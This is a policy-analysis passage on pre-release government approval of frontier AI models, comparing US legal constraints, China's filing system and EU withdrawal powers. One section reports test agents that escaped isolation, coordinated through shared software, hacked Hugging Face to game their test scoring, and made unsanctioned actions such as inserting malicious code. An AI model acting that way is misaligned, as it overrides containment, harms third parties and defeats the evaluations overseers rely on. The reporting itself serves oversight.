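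Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who had written such a program, challenged the rules in *Bernstein v. United States*. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled that Bernstein's source code, the form of a program that people write and read, was protected expression. It also held that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint, because they gave officials too much discretion and lacked firm time limits and proper court review. But the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that more of its judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed the rules before the rehearing, and the panel's opinion never became binding precedent.

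*Junger v. Daley*, which the Sixth Circuit decided in 2000, is still good law. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on a website. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but it also told judges to consider what code does when a computer runs it. A rule aimed at that function faces only intermediate scrutiny, which means it must serve a substantial public interest unrelated to suppressing expression and burden speech no more than necessary. The Second Circuit reasoned similarly in 2001 in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, when it upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs.

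Model weights have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection than source code. Programmers read source code to learn how a program works, but nobody can learn much by reading billions of numbers. Largely for this reason, Alan Rozenshtein argued in Lawfare in 2024 that the First Amendment gives no general right to distribute weights. An argument for protection is that researchers study weights with software, and that publishing them lets others check a developer's claims. But most people download weights to run the model, and a rule aimed at what the model then does fits the reasoning in *Junger* and *Corley*.

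The developer's best argument starts from the model's answers, which people read. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the First Amendment generally protects this output, even though a program has no rights of its own. They reasoned that companies express themselves through the models they design, and that users have a right to receive information and to use a model in producing their own speech. On this view, withholding a chatbot from the public is more like restricting access to speech than regulating the safety of a product. But in 2025, in a lawsuit against Character.AI over a teenager's death, a federal court in Florida declined to hold at that stage of the case that a chatbot's output was speech.

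The outcome of a court challenge may depend on which danger led officials to block a model. Blocking a model because it can break into computers by itself regulates what a machine does, while blocking one because it explains how to culture a pathogen restricts information. Courts examine restrictions on information more strictly, although the government can still win. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court applied a demanding test to a ban on giving expert advice to foreign terrorist groups and upheld the ban. Gottheimer's bill would have the NSA look for both kinds of danger, and the agency's cyber reviews would probably be easier to defend than its reviews of biological and chemical knowledge.

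*United States v. The Progressive* shows how far one court went to keep dangerous knowledge from spreading. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped a magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which its author had pieced together from public sources and interviews. The judge relied on a statute that restricted nuclear-weapons data and on officials' evidence that the article could help another country build the bomb sooner. Six months later, after other people had published similar information, the government dropped the case and the magazine printed the article.

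The case helps supporters of approval, but it is a narrow precedent. No appeals court reviewed the ruling on its merits. The judge also examined a single article, whereas an approval law would make every developer ask permission. The order did not keep the secret for long, and an order against publishing weights would be just as useless once somebody else had posted a comparable model.

If judges treated a release as speech, the procedure would matter as much as the reasons for refusal. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that licensed films, the Supreme Court required the censor to go to court and prove its case, allowed only a brief restraint in the meantime, and required a prompt judicial decision. Anthropic's draft comes closest to that model, because the Commerce Department would have to sue. A law that requires developers to get approval first, like the MONITOR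 Act, would be more vulnerable to a court challenge.

*Freedman* does not require proof of an imminent catastrophe, and the Supreme Court has since been more lenient with permit rules that do not depend on the content of speech. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), it upheld a permit rule for large events in parks, partly because the rule limited officials' discretion and let applicants go to court. An approval law with published criteria, a firm deadline and quick access to a judge would therefore have a reasonable chance of being upheld, especially if it focused on what models can do. A law that also required approval for research papers would be much harder to defend, because a paper is ordinary speech even when its subject is dangerous.

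### Whether Congress must authorise approval

Congress can regulate the sale of AI services under its power over interstate commerce. The executive branch's power to require approval without a new statute is much less certain. An executive order cannot give officials powers that neither the Constitution nor Congress has given them, as the Supreme Court held in 1952 when it stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court held that an agency claiming power over a matter of great economic and political importance must point to clear authorisation from Congress. A general requirement to get approval before releasing a frontier model would very likely count as such a matter.

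Export law gives the Commerce Department its best legal argument, because Congress deliberately wrote those powers broadly and judges are cautious about second-guessing national-security decisions. But the power to control exports does not clearly include the power to stop an American company from serving American customers. In August 2026 a group of senators asked the administration which legal authorities it would use to restrict models, and whether it would use export controls against foreign nationals inside the United States (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). If Congress passed any of the approval bills, officials would no longer have to stretch a statute written for another purpose.

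Congress would still have to word the new statute carefully. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges have decided for themselves what an unclear law means instead of accepting an agency's reasonable reading. If the statute left "substantial modification" undefined, a court could reject the regulator's definition years after developers had begun to follow it. Congress can avoid this by expressly authorizing an agency to define a term within stated limits. Gottheimer's bill, for example, would have the Commerce Department define "covered models."

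Anthropic's draft goes well beyond *Loper Bright*. Under ordinary administrative law, judges interpret the statute themselves but usually accept an agency's factual findings if the evidence reasonably supports them. The draft would remove deference on every question, so a judge would have to decide independently whether a safeguard works or how much a model helps someone make a weapon. Judges have less expertise on these questions than either side's engineers, and the same questions would recur with each new model.

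### What a refused developer could demand

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government from taking away a person's liberty or property without due process of law, and the Fourteenth applies the same limit to the states. A developer's due process claim would be much stronger if the statute made approval an entitlement than if it left the decision to officials' discretion. Mark and Scher advise defining any such entitlement exactly.

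Courts decide how much process is due using the balancing test the Supreme Court set out in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). They weigh what the person could lose, the risk that the existing procedure will produce a mistake and how much better safeguards would reduce that risk, and the public interest, including the burden of extra procedure. A frontier developer can lose a great deal if the government wrongly refuses approval, and model tests produce false alarms, so a court would probably expect the government to give written reasons and a chance to answer them.

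Secret evidence would make it harder for a developer to respond. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), a federal appeals court considered a presidential order that made a Chinese-owned company give up wind farms near a naval site in Oregon. The court held that the government should have told the company its reasons, shown it the unclassified evidence and let it respond, but that the company had no right to see classified material. If courts applied the same rule to models, a developer could see the unclassified test results that counted against it but perhaps not the questions in a classified hacking benchmark.

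In an emergency, officials may act first and hold the hearing afterwards. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court allowed orders to close dangerous mines at once because the mine owners could get a prompt hearing. The SAFE AI Act's emergency power could work the same way if the hearing followed within days. Fines might need a different procedure. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Court held that a person accused of fraud by the securities regulator has a right to a jury trial before paying civil penalties, and a developer facing a large fine could claim the same right.

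Companies have much less protection under the export powers used in June. The Export Control Reform Act exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from the usual rules on public comment and from ordinary judicial review, so companies are mainly limited to claiming that officials violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded the statute. Under a new approval law, the general rules would apply unless Congress excluded them, and a developer that was refused approval could ask a court to set the decision aside as arbitrary or unsupported by the evidence. The approval requirement would then bind more companies than the June letter did, but each would have better ways to challenge a bad decision than Anthropic had.

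## Registration in China and withdrawal powers in the European Union

Since 2023 China has required providers to satisfy officials before they open certain AI services to the public, a form of the control that the MONITOR Act would introduce in the United States. The European Union lets developers release a general-purpose model without permission, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, can later order the developer to change or withdraw it. Chinese officials mostly test for prohibited content, whereas the EU's strictest rules for models concern large-scale harm.

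### Who has to file in China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in effect since August 2023, apply to services that generate text, images, sound or video for the public in mainland China. Under Article 17, a service needs a security assessment and a filing if it can influence public opinion or mobilise people. A public chatbot plainly qualifies. A company that uses a model only internally does not have to file, and neither does a laboratory that trains one without offering it to the mainland public.

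A provider cannot lawfully launch a service of this kind until the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has accepted its filing. Filing therefore works as approval in practice, although the Chinese word for it, *bei'an*, means putting something on record and suggests only notification.

*What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide from AppInChina, a firm that helps companies enter the Chinese market, also describes a lighter procedure called registration for apps that only call a model already on file. A provider must file if it developed, fine-tuned or hosts the model itself. For example, a travel agency that sends customers' questions to Alibaba's servers would register with its local CAC office, but it would have to file if it ran Alibaba's published weights on its own computers.

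### The file and the tests

The provider carries out the security assessment or pays an outside firm to do it. The provider then applies to its provincial CAC office with the assessment report, the user agreement, the rules its staff followed to label training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Provincial officials check the documents, put questions to the model themselves and pass the file to the national CAC for a final decision. Once the service is online, the provider must prominently display the model's name and filing number.

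The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) sets out what the assessment should cover. This national standard has been in force since 1 November 2025 but is formally only recommended. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, it specifies 31 categories of risk, at least 2,000 test questions, at least 10,000 blocked keywords, and a limit of 5% on illegal or harmful material in training data.

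The pass rates come from *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a February 2024 technical document on which the standard is based, available in translation in the AGORA archive. Reviewers check the answers to at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of 300 or more questions that it should refuse. In a third test, also of at least 300 questions, it may refuse no more than 5%. These questions cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a provider can't pass by making its model refuse everything sensitive.

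With a sample of 300, a model that refuses only 93% of the questions it should would still pass the refusal test by chance about one time in ten. Its provider could raise that to more than a quarter of the time by drawing three fresh samples and submitting the best result. Officials reduce this problem by asking their own questions.

### What the tests cover

Of the 31 risks in the 2024 document, 8 concern violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state, and 9 concern discrimination. The others are commercial misconduct, violations of individuals' rights, and inaccurate or unreliable answers. The document also told providers to pay attention to the risk that models might deceive people, copy themselves, or be misused to make malware or biological weapons, but it set no test or pass rate for these dangers.

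Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, conclude that Chinese rules mainly target harmful content and security problems rather than catastrophe. They recommend that regulators require tests for catastrophic risks and make frontier developers commit in advance to safety measures for each level of capability. A national framework, updated in September 2025, discusses weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control but is not binding. Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, promised in December 2024 to assess safety before release. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking skill without publishing the results.

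The pass rates would be unsuitable for such dangers even with different questions. A 5% failure rate is tolerable if each failure is an offensive remark. But if a model gave a usable answer to 5% of requests for help with a pathogen, and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 20 times would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one usable answer. A fixed list of questions also can't show what an expert could get a model to do.

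Going further has some support inside China. In November 2026, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for a committee of the World Internet Conference with contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Tencent, called for dangerous-capability tests before deployment where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. Chinese officials already receive files, test models and withhold permission, so the filing system is a good precedent for administering approvals, though a poor one for judging whether a model is safe.

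### Waiting times, numbers and penalties

Beijing officials said in February 2026 that one-to-one guidance for applicants had cut the city's average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Beijing had filed 216 models by then, more than anywhere else in China. Providers elsewhere may wait longer because officials there have less experience with filings.

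The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of 20 November, reports a total of 1,245 filed services by the end of October. The table combines this figure with earlier totals from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), AppInChina and ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026).

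| Date | Services filed | Apps registered |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

ABC Color points out that these totals are for services, not models or companies. The CAC accepted 133 filings in September and October, more than two a day. It could hardly have accepted so many if each had needed the weeks of expert testing that a serious review of a frontier model would take.

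The newest filings include three services that run on phones and one that imitates human interaction. Rules for human-like companions took effect in July 2026. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) reports that companion services above certain thresholds, such as a million registered users, need a security assessment.

Chambers also notes that the CAC may take down public services that have not filed, especially if they have many users or generate illegal content, and that app stores must check compliance before listing a service. Much of the enforcement happens through campaigns. In a 2025 campaign supervised by Shanghai officials, platforms had removed more than 2,700 AI agents and acted against more than 1,400 accounts by June, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) reports that a national campaign had dealt with over 14,000 AI products by July 2026.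 These figures include other violations, so they do not count the providers that had skipped filing. They suggest that many small operators break the rules, while the well-known companies file.

### Published weights and the draft export controls

As worded, the 2023 measures do not appear to require a filing to publish a model's weights, because a file on a download site does not itself generate anything for the public. The duty to file falls on whoever uses the weights to run a public service in mainland China. The measures also do not cover services offered only abroad. A Chinese developer could therefore publish a model's weights worldwide, or sell access to the model outside mainland China, without filing it.

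On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed to control some of these transfers as exports. Their draft would add 40 technologies to China's export-control catalogue, 23 of them in AI. It would ban exports of 6 of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The banned technologies include certain tools for generating malicious code, and models trained on what the state classifies as "core data".

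A large model's weights, source code and training methods would need a licence if the model met any one of three tests, which ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) examines. The first is training with at least 10^26 operations, which no released Chinese model is thought to have reached. The second is having at least 2 trillion weights, which four Chinese models had exceeded, including Moonshot's Kimi K3. The third is "global leading" ability, meaning a place in the world's top ten. That ranking could be based on overall performance, training efficiency, volume of use or several other measures, so officials could apply the third test to almost any prominent model.

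The exemptions are broad. The commerce ministry told reporters, in answers reproduced in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), that the restrictions exclude technology already public through open-source release or academic papers. Foreigners could also keep using restricted models through apps, websites and programming interfaces, because the models stay in China. Installing a restricted model on computers abroad would count as an export, though a company using its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence.

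New open-source releases would also get automatic licences, so in most cases a developer would only have to report the release. Once the weights are public, the exemption covers them. The draft would therefore do little for now to keep the weights of open models in China. But it would give officials a record of each large release, and they could later tighten the licence requirements without designing a new system. ChinaTalk notes that developers have a reason to publish their biggest models before the rules become final.

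The scheme's registration rule already binds companies. Since 16 October, exporters of the listed technologies have had to register transfers with the commerce ministry in advance, and the rule also covers transfers that were already under way. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within a week, then released models as open source and licensed technology overseas, according to a state-media account in ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. Registration also applies when a foreign owner takes control of Chinese technology. ChinaTalk links this to Meta's purchase of the start-up Manus, which the authorities had reversed after a security review.

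Public comment closed on 15 November. Five days later, Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) described the scope of both the controls and the registration duty as unsettled. Even in final form, the measures would restrict exports rather than approve models as safe, because a dangerous model could still be sold inside China.

### What the European Union requires and can order

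Under the EU's AI Act, a developer can release a general-purpose model without waiting for approval. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model's training compute passing the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. It can argue that the model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. CSIS contrasts this power with American bills that rely on fixed and usually higher thresholds.

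The developer of such a model must then test it, including with simulated attacks, and assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, is one way for developers to show that they comply. According to Zhang and colleagues, the code concentrates on four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; sophisticated cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Developers who sign must define levels of risk by what a model can do, including at least one level that no current model has reached, and estimate when their models will reach it. They have two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

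Signatories also give the Commission's AI Office a report on the model by about the time of its release. The developer can start selling the model while officials read the report and ask questions. The Act does not require outside testers, so the Commission at first relies heavily on the developer's own evidence.

If European Commission officials are worried about a model, they can demand documents and evaluate it themselves or through independent experts, with access to its source code if necessary. The Commission can then require the developer to comply with its duties. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can order the developer to reduce that risk. It can also restrict a model's availability, or order the developer to withdraw or recall it. The Commission can fine developers that disobey up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or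 €15 million, whichever is higher.

Developers' duties under these rules, including notification, began on 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's powers to demand information, evaluate models, order withdrawal and impose fines took effect on 2 August 2026. As of December 2026, the withdrawal power is four months old, which is too new to judge how readily the Commission will use it.

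### Speed, error and foreign developers

A Chinese provider in Beijing waits about two months on average before launching a model, while a developer in the EU does not have to wait. But officials need longer to stop a model in the EU. The Commission has to gather evidence and hear the developer before withdrawing a model, and the developer can then challenge the decision in the EU's courts, whereas Chinese officials can prevent a launch by not accepting the provider's filing.

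Whether a government reviews a model before or after release matters more when the harm can't be undone. If a chatbot defames people, ordering a correction afterwards is usually good enough, and holding back every new chatbot for two months would be expensive. If a model's weights are public and turn out to help with biological weapons, a withdrawal order comes too late. The EU examines the more serious dangers but acts after a model is released. China requires registration before release but hardly tests for those dangers. A government that wanted approval for safety reasons would need to examine them before release, and neither system offers evidence of how often such a review would be wrong.

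China regulates foreign companies by controlling access. Officials can block a foreign service that does not comply and keep it out of app stores, so a company that wants Chinese customers has to file. One example is "Apple Intelligence", whose filing expanded to tablets and laptops in November 2026, according to a headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). These controls are effective against online services but do much less to stop someone in China from running a foreign model's weights privately.

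The EU relies on fines to enforce its rules. The AI Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, and developers from outside the EU must appoint a representative there. Fines are a strong threat to American companies with large European sales, but a weak one to a laboratory that publishes weights for free and has no European assets. This gap matters in practice because ChinaTalk cites estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 operations, which is twice the EU's threshold and a fifth of the one in China's export draft.

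## What approval at release misses and what it costs

Serious harm can happen before release, while a developer is testing a model or using it in-house, and it can also come from foreign developers who don't need American approval. Requiring approval also delays access to useful models and gives officials power they can abuse.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agent mainly responsible ran on a research model that the company never intended to release. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack, and ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they left each other messages through shared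 software, reached the internet, and on 11 July began running commands on Hugging Face's servers. They obtained credentials and some private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its agents were behind it.

Three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how software scored the test, so that they could cheat on tasks that were often impossible.

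A rule about releases would not have applied, because OpenAI was not releasing anything. Requiring approval could lead to more such incidents, since testers measure a dangerous ability by letting a model use it. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, including an attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project.

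However, OpenAI's safeguards for its public products would probably have helped. The company later found that running its models in the public ChatGPT set-up could make them more than a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same test, and that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI had not applied these protections to the test. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part and copied some private data into a public dataset, in the same week that officials cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch. Officials who review a product with its safeguards on learn little about how the same model will behave with them off.

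### Stronger models kept in-house

Anthropic also uses models that it does not sell. In August its staff were heavily using an unreleased "Model 2" for coding, agent work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company was less confident in its risk assessment for this model than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in ability. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that by November, employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes an Anthropic spokesperson's response that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

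Approval at release could widen the gap between internal and public models. While a developer waits for officials, it can use the finished model for its own research, and if it expects a refusal it may never apply. Kwon and Casper (2026) warn in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that the most capable systems may stay inside companies, where oversight is weakest. The events of June offer a little evidence. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used a chart by the evaluator METR to compare Anthropic's internal and public models from late February to late September 2026. The internal models led by an average of about 5 points on a capability index, or 5.4 when Brinton accounted for the period when Fable 5 was off the market.

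The incentive is limited because developers need customers to pay for the next training run, so a wait of a month or two is unlikely to make them give up sales. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview when no law required it to, so part of the gap comes from the models' dangers and would exist without regulation.

A law could apply as soon as a developer starts using a model in-house, but it would have to define such use. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues found in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that most of the definitions of "deploy" they examined could extend beyond public or commercial release, but a definition that only might cover in-house use is a weak basis for punishing anyone. California's SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act are more explicit. They require large developers to review their risk assessments before using a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, though neither act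 defines "extensively", as Kwon and Casper point out. Both also require quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, but regulators do not receive the underlying test data and cannot independently check the summaries.

Internal models also change more continuously than products do. To deal with this, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that the developer file a digital fingerprint of a model's exact weights with an auditor. For a fixed period, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90, the developer could use that version only for safety testing. Any further training changes the fingerprint, so the developer could not quietly substitute a later version. Training could continue during the wait, and the auditor could allow early use in an emergency.

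Dario Amodei's November outline included a similar wait before a new model helps to build its successor. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would also require the developer to offer the model to the public for at least 90 days before that. Combined with an approval requirement, this would remove the advantage of keeping a model in-house, because a model that officials refused to approve could not help with research either. But it would also pressure developers to release models that should stay internal, and officials to approve them.

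Requiring approval before training starts would protect against more risks, but officials would need to know about every large training run. In one method Belfield describes, auditors send cryptographic challenges to random chips in a data centre. A chip that does not respond in time may be in use for an undeclared run.

Rules on internal use are harder to enforce than rules on release, because outsiders rarely see a breach. Kwon and Casper think employees may be the only reliable source of information, so whistleblowers would need legal protection. They also mention barring a company from releasing models until it shows that its internal use complies. Approval at release would then help even against dangers that arise earlier, because officials could withhold it to enforce the rules on internal use.

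### Rivals that need no approval

A foreign developer can publish a model's weights without US approval, and nobody can recall the copies. If a comparable model will soon be free to download, refusing to approve an American one mostly delays harm. The length of the delay depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag between open-weight and closed models by taking an open-weight model's score on a combined index and finding when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears.

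Other estimates are longer. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, put the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Britain's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public tests, so the private results may be a better guide to real ability.

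The share of this lead lost to a review is the review's length divided by the length of the lead. The table assumes that rivals face no delay, that they learn nothing from the American model's release, and that the whole review comes after the developer would otherwise have launched.

| Estimated lead | Used by a 30-day review | Used by a 60-day review |
|---|---|---|
| 64 days (Raschka, when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out) | 47% | 94% |
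| 93 days (Raschka, on 3 December) | 32% | 65% |
| 134 days (Mozilla's 4.4 months) | 22% | 45% |
| 274 days (nine months, from private tests) | 11% | 22% |

On Raschka's December figure, a 30-day review takes away about a third of the lead and a 60-day review about two thirds. If every American release waits 30 days, a 93-day lead falls to 63 days and stays there, unless the delays also slow development, for instance by reducing the revenue that pays for training. In *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, thezvi quotes a commentator who predicted that Chinese developers would start closing the gap immediately if every American release were slow, but the longer wait itself would help them only once, rather than with each release.

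The figures also cover only public models. Raschka notes that American developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Because a review at release does not stop these developers from training their next model, it reduces their commercial lead much more than their technical lead.

A delay shortens the lead by less if rivals build on released models. Suppose a rival can't finish its own model until it has trained on the American model's answers. A 30-day delay then holds up both models by 30 days and leaves the lead unchanged. If the rival depends on those answers for only half of its progress, the delay holds it up by 15 days and shortens the lead by the other 15, or 16% of a 93-day lead. Kimi K3, released earlier in 2026, seems to have depended only partly on copying. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi judged that copying from Claude clearly played a part but was nothing close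 to the whole explanation. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, also thought that copying could not explain the model's performance, according to Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3*. Both judgements suggest that the loss is nearer to a third of the lead than to zero.

An approval requirement would particularly disadvantage an American company that publishes weights. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was already 175 days behind the closed frontier when its weights came out on 1 December, while Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its release. Waiting 30 more days for approval would have put Ergo 205 days behind.

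The best argument for a review despite all this is that a few months can be valuable if people use them to repair software, which is why maintainers were given early access to Mythos Preview. The hardware needed to run the largest open models also limits the number of attackers. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up uses at least 64 specialised chips. But a well-funded criminal group could rent those chips, so the most capable attackers could still run the model.

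### What people lose by waiting

The clearest benefit at stake is computer security, because attackers do not have to wait. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* described the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turning security fixes for the Firefox browser, which were public but had not yet reached users, into working attacks for about $1,000 each. A defender with better tools could find and repair such flaws sooner. However, according to thezvi's *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, the White House told Anthropic in the spring not to give more organisations access to Mythos Preview. European officials had been pressing for access for their own important companies. The tech policy analyst Neil Chilson thought this refusal did little harm but set a worrying precedent.

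Research on drug regulation has measured what approval costs. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman studied the 1962 law that made FDA approval compulsory and required companies to prove that each new drug worked. Companies introduced about 42 new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman fitted a statistical model to the earlier years, attributed the whole fall to the law, and estimated that patients lost as much as they would have from a 5% to 10% tax on prescriptions.

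That method cannot separate the law's effect from the effects of other changes at the time, such as a shortage of easy discoveries. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas therefore compared the United States with Britain in a 1978 study. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If American research productivity would have fallen as much as Britain's without the American rules, then the rules roughly halved it, a large effect but much smaller than the one Peltzman estimated.

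Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return the agency has worked to deadlines. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated how much sooner drugs reached the market as a result, and used sales data to value the extra time. They estimated that the earlier access was worth the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper limit for the harm from drugs submitted under the new system and later withdrawn for safety reasons was 56,000 years of life lost.

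But deadlines can also make decisions worse. A 2008 study by Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn in the *New England Journal of Medicine* found that the odds of a later safety withdrawal were about five times as high for drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline as for drugs it approved at other times. Withdrawals are rare, so the margin of error was wide, and FDA staff disputed the data. A 2012 study by Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems after approvals just before a deadline. For AI, this suggests that hiring enough testers is a better way to shorten reviews than setting deadlines that too few testers have to meet.

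The direction of these effects probably carries over to AI models, but their size does not. The 1962 law made companies run trials to prove that a drug worked, while the AI proposals mostly concern danger and would add weeks or months rather than years. A patient with an untreatable disease may have no substitute for a new drug, but most users of a delayed model can keep using the previous one and lose only the improvement. If a new model is worth $100 million a month more to its users than the old one, a 30-day review costs them about $100 million, however long the model then stays on sale.

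The benefits of approval are harder to compare. A bad drug mostly harms the people who take it, and researchers can count how many were harmed. A dangerous AI model might harm millions of people who never used it, or nobody at all, and the drug studies cannot show how often a review would prevent such harm.

### Large firms and political leverage

Reviews take up a larger share of a small company's budget. If preparing the application and answering testers' questions costs $5 million, that is 0.5% of a $1 billion training budget but 10% of a $50 million one. Thresholds can exempt the smallest developers, but not developers with little revenue that publish powerful models. If an authority also made every developer of a powerful model promise to monitor users and withdraw the model on request, it would in effect ban open weights, because developers can't do either once the weights are public.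 That would leave the market to companies that sell online services.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models and stand to gain from greater scrutiny of them, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). In 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought Clark's fears were sincere. They may well be, but a rule can protect large firms whatever its supporters believe.

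The government's unpublished framework for reviews has already given large firms an advantage. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that officials previewed it to selected technology companies in August and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, had earlier objected to letting executives help design the reviews, and proposed a network of university and nonprofit institutes to test models independently.

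Officials could also use approval to extract favours from companies. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, points out that a company would need the government's permission before it could earn revenue from a new model. One administration might ask for proof that the model won't help to build cyberweapons, and a later one might ask why it disagrees with federal policy. Approval also poses a risk to competition. According to thezvi, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff in June that the government would approve access to GPT-5.6 customer by customer, which gave officials a say in which businesses got a better tool first.

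But the government has such leverage even without an approval law. Early in 2026 the Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over the company's safety limits. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). Loesel would rely on voluntary testing by a Commerce Department unit, but the events of June showed how easily officials can make a voluntary arrangement compulsory.

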